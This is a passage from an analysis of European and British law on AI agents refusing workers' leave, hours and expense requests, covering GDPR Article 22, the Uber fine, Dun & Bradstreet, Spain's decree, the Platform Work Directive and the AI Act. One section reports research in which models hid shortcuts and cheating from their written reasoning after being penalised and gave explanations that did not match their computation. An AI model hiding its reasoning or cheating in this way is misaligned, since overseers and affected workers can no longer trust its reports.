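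If the sales engineer complains that software refused his hotel bill, it won't be enough for his employer to say that a manager approved the rejection. The employer will need to show who the manager was, what they knew about the travel policy, which documents they could access and whether anyone asked the engineer for his side. An approval log that contains just a name and a time shows only who the manager was.

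### The fine of €824,990,000

Three years later, on 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for deactivations that it found had involved no human at all. Its findings appear in the European Data Protection Board's short summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The case started in France in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

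Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income through Uber while their accounts were closed.

The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22's prohibition. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, in breach of Article 13, which requires controllers to tell people about such decision-making when they collect their data. The authority says Uber has since stopped both violations.

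Uber disputes much of this. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to contest suspensions, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. The two sides disagree about the facts on that point, and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* makes them less clear. It reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would suggest that it once did, though the wording may just be a loose paraphrase.

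Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total for those drivers either, so nobody outside the case can say how many drivers lost work, or for how long.

The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital advertising, put the fine at about 1.85% of that turnover, where the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn large fines on technology companies after years of appeals. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

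The fine is useful to ordinary employees in two ways. The authority treated even a temporary suspension as significant because the driver could not earn during it. Like the ruling on ride allocation, this helps hourly workers more than salaried ones. The authority also gave Uber no credit for letting drivers dispute a suspension afterwards. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

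The fine gives less guidance than the 2023 judgment on how good a review has to be. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", in the CNIL's words, and a company with nobody in the process fails any version of the test. The judgment is more useful to an employer whose manager clicks through a queue of decisions.

More cases may follow. In November 2026, European regulators chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of their 2027 joint enforcement action, according to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*. The CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* describes the subject as recruitment using AI. The action doesn't cover agents that handle leave and expenses, but inspectors who ask recruiters how closely they look at rejected applications will be applying the same Article 22. An HR department that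 can't show how closely its staff review the recruitment software's decisions will probably struggle to show it for its leave agent.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, without retroactive effect. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

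The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) moved the idea of meaningful human involvement from guidance into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act keeps the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect.

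A British employer can let an agent make significant decisions without showing that automation is necessary for the contract or obtaining explicit consent. It still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and it cannot rely on one new ground. It must also tell workers about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The sales engineer's employer benefits most from this because, if it offers him these safeguards, it doesn't have to argue that the contract requires software to refuse hotel bills, as it would in Germany or France.

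The clerk's position changes much less. A British employer still can't leave a significant decision to software if it uses health data, even in part, unless one of two conditions is met. Either the clerk has given explicit consent, or the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. In its account of the regulator's draft guidance, the law firm Slaughter and May also distinguishes between a more relaxed position for decisions without sensitive data and more onerous rules for decisions with it.

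Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. A future government could therefore declare a certain kind of quick check sufficient or insufficient without passing another Act.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), "ADM" means solely automated decisions with significant effects, the only decisions to which the four safeguards apply. The draft's impact assessment (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to a legal note on recruitment published by Chambers, the main requirement for employers is that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to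 change the outcome. This requirement is close to the European guidelines.

The law firm Baker McKenzie observes that the reform was supposed to make automated decisions easier, but that guidance on AI in recruitment from the regulator, the ICO, seems to take a much narrower approach. The new law will probably not end arguments about rubber-stamping, because whether employers owe workers the safeguards now depends on whether the human review was more than a rubber stamp.

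### Fifty refusals in ten minutes

If an agent proposes fifty refusals and a manager confirms them all in ten minutes, the manager spends an average of twelve seconds on each, enough to read a name, a date and one line of reasons.

Neither the EU nor the UK sets a minimum time for review, and twelve seconds isn't always too short. The manager can see in that time that €190 is more than €150, but can't find out that a colleague had approved the higher rate in a chat message. That would require asking the engineer and waiting for his answer. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "reject", with no way to put a case aside, the manager can't take the relevant facts into account even if they want to.

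The average may also hide large differences in how the manager treated each request. Suppose the manager spent three minutes on each of three doubtful requests. That leaves one minute for the other forty-seven, or little more than a second each. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so the three could count as human decisions while the forty-seven remain the agent's.

The employer might reply that the manager had already considered the question. Perhaps all fifty people wanted the same Friday off, and the manager had decided weeks ago that nobody could be away during stocktaking. That is a better argument than "I trust the software", because the manager knows the reason for each refusal. Still, the case resembles the speed-camera fine, which is automated under the European guidelines even though people set the limit. The manager would have to read the requests to find out whether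 anyone had a particular reason for needing that Friday off, such as a funeral.

If a court decides that the manager's clicks were not meaningful review, every refusal on the list that has a legal or similarly significant effect is prohibited in the EU unless an exception covers it. Where the exception is contract or consent, the worker can use Article 22(3) to get a proper review, which will have to take longer than the manager's twelve seconds. The employer can't defend refusals that no exception covers by offering to review them afterwards. It has to have a competent person decide them, find a valid exception or stop letting the agent refuse such requests.

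In Britain, the same finding means that the significant refusals were automated decisions. The law mostly allows these, with requests involving health data as the main exception, but the employer needed all four safeguards. An employer that believed its manager was making the decisions has probably not set them up. It won't have told the sales engineer that software refused his claim, for example, or given him a way to challenge the refusal. For future decisions, it can tell workers that software decides and give them access to a real reviewer. The manager can then stop clicking through the queue.

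In either place, these rules give the call-centre worker no right to a reviewer for a refusal below the threshold, such as that of her two days, so the manager's speed makes no difference under them.

Properly checking a queue of fifty refusals, at three minutes each, would take two and a half hours, and an employer that bought an agent to save managers' time won't welcome that. It could instead have the agent ask workers for missing facts before proposing a refusal, so that fewer doubtful cases reach the queue. Reviewing refusals only on request would take fifteen minutes if five of the fifty workers objected. In the EU, though, an employer can do this for significant decisions only if it has a valid exception.

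A worker will usually find it hard to prove that nobody read her request. She can ask for her own data, which may include when the manager confirmed the refusal, but she has no general right to see the other forty-nine entries. A regulator can demand the full log, as can a court in many countries. Fifty confirmations between 9:00 and 9:10 would be strong evidence that nobody read the requests, and after the Amsterdam judgment an employer should expect to have to explain them.

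## What explanation can a worker demand?

The call-centre worker can't show that her leave request was wrongly refused until she knows what the refusal was based on. Her employer might have told staff in advance that an agent decides leave requests, and how. It might have to give her a copy of the data it holds about her, or its reasons for this particular refusal. An employer can do one of these properly without giving her the information the others would provide. Neither a paragraph on "automated leave management" in the staff handbook nor a printout of her remaining leave would explain why she was refused Thursday and Friday off.

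### What Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, the employer must give workers advance information about its use of their data, without being asked. Article 13 covers data that the employer collects from the worker, such as the text of her request, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a team leader's note. Article 15 gives the worker a right of access. If she asks, the employer normally has a month to send her a copy of her data and explain what it uses the data for.

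All three articles contain the same clause about automated decisions. If a decision falls under Article 22, the employer must tell the worker that software makes it and what consequences to expect, and must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The clause doesn't require an employer to explain the logic of a refusal that is too minor for Article 22, or one in which a manager was meaningfully involved. The payroll clerk can therefore probably demand an explanation of how the agent handled her request for a later start. The sales engineer has a reasonable argument for one, and the call-centre worker probably has no such right.

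The right to a copy applies to all three, however minor the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, with extracts from documents where the person needs them to understand the data. The clerk could use this right to obtain the medical report that the agent failed to find, and prove that her employer's health service had it. The sales engineer would see that his claim reached the agent without his manager's message. The copy is less useful to the call-centre worker. It would include the entry recording her refusal, but the employer may withhold her colleague's leave dates because they are data about the colleague.

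### A refused phone contract in Austria

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because recital 71 mentions an explanation in those terms but the articles do not. The Court of Justice largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a case about a company that assesses people's creditworthiness.

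A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated CK's finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, but the Vienna city administration, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already disclosed enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to explain.

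The Court held that a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right, since a person who doesn't understand a decision can't effectively use Article 22(3) to comment on it or contest it.

Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not have been enough, because most people couldn't use either. An employer can't meet the duty by giving the clerk forty pages of the agent's instructions. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. For example, the employer could tell the sales engineer that the agent would have accepted his hotel bill with his manager's approval attached.

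A controller that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An employer would find it hard to argue that "eight people must be at work" is a trade secret. The software company's instructions to the model are more plausibly trade secrets, and so are the signs of fraud that an expense agent looks for, because employees who know them can avoid them.

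The Court was asked about the explanation, not about how serious a decision must be to fall under Article 22, so the judgment is weak authority on seriousness. Still, the sales engineer's lawyer will surely mention that the Court treated the refusal of a contract worth €10 a month as an automated decision under that article. British courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

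Under Article 15 of the GDPR, workers get an explanation only if they ask for one, and the answer can take a month, which is little use for urgent requests. The EU's Platform Work Directive and Article 86 of its AI Act also require explanations of some individual decisions. California has its own rules on notice.

### Spain's decree on workplace algorithms

Spain has gone further than the GDPR on advance information. Royal Decree 723/2026 took effect on 5 October 2026 and partly implements a 2019 EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions. Under Article 3.2.k, employers must tell each worker in writing about the existence of any algorithmic or automated decision-making systems (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). If such a system feeds into decisions on hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work, dismissal or other working conditions,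 the employer must also explain the system's guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

This duty doesn't depend on Article 22's threshold. In Spain, the call-centre worker could therefore learn that an agent compares the team calendar with a minimum staffing level, even though they probably can't demand an explanation of the logic under the GDPR. An earlier version, a March draft that the labour ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) published as *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), required employers to disclose only that a system processing personal data existed and which conditions it affected.

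New employees must receive the information before they start work, and employers must announce changes by the day they take effect. The rules generally apply to employment lasting more than four weeks. Existing staff have to ask for the information. Rijo puts the employer's time to answer at 30 working days, or about six weeks, while the press release from the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social (2026) gives 30 days. For some other items, an employer may refer to a law or collective agreement, but it has to describe the algorithms in concrete terms.

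Leave decisions very probably fall within the decree. They concern working time, and the March draft already listed the procedure for fixing holidays among the terms that employers must put in writing. The clerk's starting time also concerns working time. The sales engineer has to rely on the phrase "other working conditions", because repayment of a hotel bill is not obviously pay.

The decree does not appear to entitle any of them to reasons for an individual refusal. The duty Rijo describes concerns how a system works in general, and the March draft's chapter on information had no rule about individual decisions. A Spanish employer could give staff an excellent description of its leave agent and then refuse the call-centre worker's request with the words "not approved".

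Until now, Spanish employers owed such information to workers' representatives under a 2021 law. Diario Sabemos' *Tu jefe ya no necesita conocerte para decidir sobre ti* (2026) says the decree turns this collective right into an individual one. The new right may be open to legal challenge. The Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law, allows a decree to set the "terms and time limits" of the information, and El Derecho's *Nuevas obligaciones de información laboral* (2026) cites the clause on algorithms as the clearest example of doubt about how far that power extends. An employer could argue that only parliament can create a new right for individual workers.

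### Why an agent's own account may be wrong

The Court of Justice asked for the principles "actually applied". With a fixed rule engine, the employer can supply them by looking up the condition that the request failed to meet. This is harder with an AI agent, because its model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit what came before. Asked why it refused the leave, it generates the answer in the same way, not from a stored record of what caused the refusal. The answer "three colleagues are already away" may well be correct, but the model could produce the same sentence if it had misread the date.

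In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a small case in which an AI model gave a sensible explanation that didn't match its computation. They traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, while it correctly added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

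Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out something that changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and their percentages may differ.

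Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning reveals much more when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. This offers little reassurance about routine refusals, because they are mostly easy decisions, and a model can compare seven with eight without writing anything down.

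Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a report of 13 October 2026 on a new model, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, had earlier produced the same effect on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide them and kept cheating.

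An employer could run into a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent's reasons sometimes mention illness, the legal department objects, and the supplier trains the agent to stop mentioning it. The next time the agent refused the clerk's request, its reasons would not mention her arthritis, whether or not it had affected the decision.

These experiments show that an employer can't treat an HR agent's message as proof of why the agent refused a request. However, none of them involved an HR agent, and they don't show that such an agent's explanations are usually false.

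### What the employer can disclose instead

The software around the model can keep a more reliable record. It can log which version of the rule the agent retrieved, every tool call the agent made, what records came back and when, the version of the model, and the entry the agent wrote in the HR system. The model doesn't write this log, so the log won't contain a plausible story in place of what happened. The log can show the employer that the agent read the calendar before refusing, but not how the model used what it read.

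The employer can partly fill the gap by rerunning the request on the same version of the model with only one fact changed. If the agent refuses all ten times with three colleagues away and approves all ten times with two away, the employer has good grounds for telling the worker that one more person at work would have changed the result. Repetition matters because the same model can give different answers to the same request. If the agent approves only seven times out of ten with two away, the employer has no simple explanation and should probably not let the agent decide alone.

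Telling a worker which fact would have changed the outcome is especially useful here, because each of the three wrong refusals happened when the agent's file lacked such a fact.

| Request | Rule applied | What the agent found | What would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days' leave | Eight of eleven must be at work | Three colleagues on leave | One fewer colleague away |
| Start at ten | A medical report is required | No report in the personnel file | A report, or confirmation that one exists |
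| Hotel bill of €190 | Limit of €150 without prior approval | No approval attached | The manager's message |

Each worker could respond to the last column straight away. The clerk would also need to know that the agent searched only her personnel file. Otherwise "no report found" sounds like an accusation that she never handed one in.

A poor explanation of the leave refusal might read:

> Unfortunately, we cannot approve your request for annual leave because of operational requirements. We understand how important time off is and encourage you to submit other dates.

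It is polite, and probably true in the sense that staffing was the reason. But she can't tell from it whether software or her team leader decided, which rule was the obstacle, or what information to correct. An adequate explanation would be only a little longer:

> Our leave agent refused your request for Thursday 14 and Friday 15 January. No person has reviewed the decision yet. At least eight of your team's eleven members must be at work each weekday (leave policy, section 4, version of 1 December). When the agent read the team calendar on Wednesday 6 January at 10:42, it showed three colleagues on leave on both days, so your absence would leave seven people at work. The agent would have approved the request if one fewer colleague had been on leave each day. If the calendar is wrong, or you have a reason we should consider, you can reply to this message. Your operations manager can change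 the decision and will answer by Friday 8 January.

She now knows that the calendar counts her colleague as absent, and she can reply that the colleague cancelled that leave. The message doesn't name anyone, so it reveals little about the other three. It also contains no claim about what the agent "considered". The employer can check every sentence about the refusal against the log, the policy or a repeated run. The employer shouldn't add "your reason for taking leave did not affect this decision" unless it has tested that claim, because the agent read about the house move.

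European data protection law probably doesn't require her employer to send this message, for the reasons given above. For a refusal that does fall under Article 22, such as the clerk's, a message like this comes close to the explanation the Court of Justice described in Dun & Bradstreet.

### Whether workers need evidence more than explanations

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that explanations get too much attention. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 understands the decision better but still can't check the score, compare it with other people's or find out what would have changed it. She needs evidence to challenge the decision. On this view, even the long message above is only the employer's version of events, and the worker who receives it has to trust that the calendar showed three people away.

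Stewart supports the argument with 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in employment and six other fields. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, or 93%. Those who obtained none won one of eleven. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with evidence, 94% won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none at all. The four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

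These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem, as Stewart largely acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and companies often settle once damaging documents come out. The strength of a case could therefore explain why someone both obtained the evidence and won. Stewart calls the finding diagnostic and does not claim that giving people evidence would make them win.

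The coding method adds another problem. Stewart classified all the cases alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and gave 47 the same classification for access to evidence. That shows consistency, but not that a second person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access to evidence if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims tend to have better cases anyway, so part of the link between evidence and success may come from how access was defined. The figures for cases without evidence are also very small, and two of the study's tables give different numbers of defeats among them, ten and twelve.

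The cases also don't resemble a refused day off. One employment example is an American settlement of $365,000 with iTutorGroup, whose recruitment software rejected older applicants. The regulator could prove this by comparing results across many applicants. The study counted a settlement as a success only if it was worth at least $50,000, so it would not have counted an employer quietly repaying the sales engineer's €190. The study can't show how often workers with evidence win small disputes inside a company, where most arguments about leave and expenses end.

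The distinction between explanation and evidence also matters less for these requests than for a credit score, because the worker can check the explanation herself. If the employer says that three colleagues are on leave, she can look at the team calendar or ask them, whereas a score of 0.73 gives her nothing comparable to check. If the employer attaches the relevant log entry, she has the evidence too.

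Stewart's main proposal is to let people test the system themselves. After an adverse decision, they would have 30 days to request access to a test version, where they could change details of their case up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision for these tests. A large change in the result after a trivial change in the input would be grounds for appeal.

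This test would be excessive for one hotel bill, and it wouldn't have uncovered any of the three missing facts. The call-centre worker could discover that the agent approves her leave when only two colleagues are away, but she would still have to find out that one of the three was coming to work. The test would be far more useful to the clerk if she suspected that the agent treats people with arthritis differently. She could submit the same request for a later start, give childcare as the reason, and see whether the agent still required a document. An employer that had never made this comparison couldn't tell her the result, however detailed its explanation.

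## What do the EU's platform work and AI laws add?

The GDPR gives a worker little help against a refusal that is minor or that a manager took a real part in. Two newer EU laws relax these limits for some workers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, protects people who work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. The AI Act applies in any workplace, but most of its protections for workers depend on whether the software counts as "high-risk".

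### When software takes or supports a platform's decision

Under the directive, a digital labour platform provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, by organising individuals' paid work. The definition covers only platforms that use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The rules on these systems protect self-employed couriers as well as employed ones.

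Under the directive, an "automated decision-making system" is one used to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people, including decisions about their earnings and working time. The word "support" closes the main loophole in the GDPR. A manager's careful check may take a refusal outside Article 22, but however long that check took, the platform still owes the worker an explanation under the directive because software supported the decision.

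It is uncertain how much software must do to "support" a decision. If a manager refuses leave after counting absences in an electronic calendar, the calendar has helped only by displaying data. A court could reasonably require the software to do more, such as produce a score or a recommendation.

The directive may also cover smaller decisions. A system must be used for significant decisions to meet the directive's definition, but Article 11 then grants an explanation for "any decision" that the system takes or supports. Suppose a delivery platform uses one agent to assign shifts and answer leave requests. The agent qualifies because shifts determine what couriers earn, so a courier could argue that the platform must explain even a decision to refuse a single day's leave. The platform would reply that each decision must itself be significant. The wording supports the courier's argument, but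 no court has settled the point.

### From the refusal to the correction

Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or to do something equally detrimental. It has no exception for contract or consent, so a platform can't suspend a driver automatically and offer a review later. The article doesn't define how much the person must do, so the argument about rubber-stamping that Uber lost in Amsterdam could come up again.

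Software may still make other decisions, such as refusing leave. Suppose the call-centre worker delivered meals for a platform instead, and on 6 January its agent refused her leave for 14 and 15 January. Article 11 entitles her to an oral or written explanation "without undue delay". She can also discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority needed for the role. This could solve her problem, because she could mention that her colleague had cancelled her own leave.

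Platforms must give workers written reasons for some decisions by the day they take effect, even if the worker doesn't ask. These include account suspensions, refusals to pay for work done and decisions affecting essential aspects of the contract. If the sales engineer worked for a platform, he probably couldn't demand written reasons for the decision about his hotel bill, because repaying an expense isn't payment for work. He could still ask for an explanation.

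Workers can then ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply without undue delay and within two weeks. The heading of Article 11 and the recitals refer to human review, which is an argument against letting a second agent write the replies. But the paragraph on reviews doesn't expressly require a person to carry them out, so a platform might try to use one.

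If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. The article, as published in 2024, requires correction within two weeks of the decision itself. A courier who asked for a review on 16 January could wait until 30 January for a reply, although any correction was due by 20 January. Both dates are too late for a house move on the 14th, so she would have to rely on the words "without undue delay".

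The duty to correct a mistaken refusal applies only if the refusal infringes a right. The payroll clerk would have the best claim, under disability law. The call-centre worker would have to show that her contract or national law gave her a right to those two days, or to a proper decision about them.

The directive also requires governments to protect workers from adverse treatment for complaining, and to ensure that courts can order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. It protects the staff who oversee the software from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job. Similar protection could have helped the Polish employment officers who were afraid to correct their software. Breaches of the rules on algorithmic management can lead to fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

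Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, broadly people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. That regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. A self-employed person who finds customers through an app may therefore have to work out which law applies before asking for a review.

### Four countries on time

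EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. EUobserver's own article, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), also reports a warning from unions that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

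The rest are at very different stages. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. They counted only three countries as finished and did not include Lithuania.

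A courier in Berlin can't sue a private platform under Article 11 in the meantime. A directive binds governments, and the Court of Justice does not let one private party enforce an untransposed directive against another. The courier can ask a German judge to interpret existing German law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of the German law allows. A worker who loses money because a government was late to transpose the directive may also be able to claim compensation from the state, under a 1991 ruling about unpaid wages in Italy, but this requires a second lawsuit, which few people will bring over a day off.

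The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a €34 million fine on Germany for its delay in transposing a directive protecting whistleblowers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that on deadline day the Commission urged governments to transpose the platform work directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". Until they do, couriers in those countries still have the GDPR, which the Dutch authority used to fine Uber.

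### Is a leave agent high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and lists most of them in Annex III. Point 4 of the annex covers employment. Besides recruitment software, it includes AI systems intended to make decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships", decide on promotion or termination, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers.

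The clerk's request fits the first of these descriptions best, because she wants to change her working hours, which are a term of employment. The leave request is a less certain fit. The worker's lawyer would say that leave is a basic term of any job and that "affecting" is a broad word. The employer could answer that the refusal did not change how many days' leave she had, so the agent applied the terms without affecting them. The expense claim is the weakest of the three, unless the contract promises repayment.

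The high-risk classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on each request. If a supplier sells one agent to handle leave, hours and disability requests, the agent is probably high-risk as a whole. An employer can't avoid this by building its own agent from a general office assistant, because under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

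The AI Act covers only AI, and its recitals exclude software that merely follows rules set by people. The Act therefore does not cover the scheduling sliders and automatic leave denials that already account for many refusals, although the Platform Work Directive would cover them when a platform uses them.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The grounds for exemption include performing "a narrow procedural task" and only preparing for an assessment. The recitals give examples such as turning unstructured text into structured data and detecting duplicate applications. An agent that only extracts the dates from "Thursday and Friday of next week" easily qualifies, as does one that finds the relevant page of the travel policy for a manager.

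The exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence the outcome. An agent that records "declined" does influence it, even if the employer describes the simple comparison of seven people with eight as a procedural task, because that comparison decides whether the worker gets her leave. An agent that only recommends a refusal probably influences the outcome too, if managers usually follow its advice.

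A system that otherwise qualifies for the exemption loses it if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so the test is whether the system evaluates a person. Counting absences in a calendar doesn't meet that test. But if an expense tool that only sorts claims for a manager puts employees with a history of rejected claims at the top, it evaluates their reliability and can't use the exemption. An agent that assesses whether the clerk's symptoms justify a later start is evaluating her health. An agent that only checks her file for a medical report is harder to classify, but it probably doesn't qualify for the exemption anyway because it decides the outcome.

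### Oversight, notice and Article 86

Under Article 14, a high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that knew its team calendar was regularly out of date could struggle to meet the duty on input data.

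This is oversight of the system as a whole. A supervisor could monitor the agent's error rate, check a sample every week and still never see the sales engineer's claim. The articles don't entitle the engineer to have anyone examine it.

Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the agent counted as high-risk, the call-centre worker would at least learn that the refusal might not have come from her team leader, but she would not learn the reason for it.

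Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in an employer's decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the employer bases the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

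Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, which doesn't mean "solely" on that basis, so the clerk might be able to use it even after a proper review by an HR officer, when the GDPR doesn't entitle her to an explanation of the logic. That is its main use for these workers, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The benefit is modest, since the article sets no deadline and gives her no right to have the decision reviewed or corrected. Article 86 doesn't help the call-centre worker, because it has the same threshold for serious effects as the GDPR.

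### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them in the same package as its changes to the GDPR, and the delay became law much faster. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, employers don't owe workers the oversight or notice described in Articles 14 and 26.

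Article 86 does not appear to be postponed. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and assign duties to the companies involved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement and remedies, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

In practice, a worker who relied on Article 86 today could easily lose. Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed part. An employer can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 does not yet apply to anything. The worker can answer that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

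The employer could also rely on Article 111, under which systems already in use when the high-risk rules start fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could keep an agent installed in 2026 outside Article 86 even after December 2027. But suppliers often replace the models in their agents, and a court might consider a new model a significant change. A cautious employer would explain the decision now, since explaining one refusal costs much less than litigating any of these points.

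### The employees in between

The differences between the three laws are easiest to see side by side.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Platform Work Directive, once transposed | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | People working through platforms | Anyone affected by a listed high-risk system |
| Does it apply if a manager took a real part? | No | Yes, if software supported the decision | Yes, if the decision was based on the system's output |
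| Minor refusals | No | Arguably yes | No |
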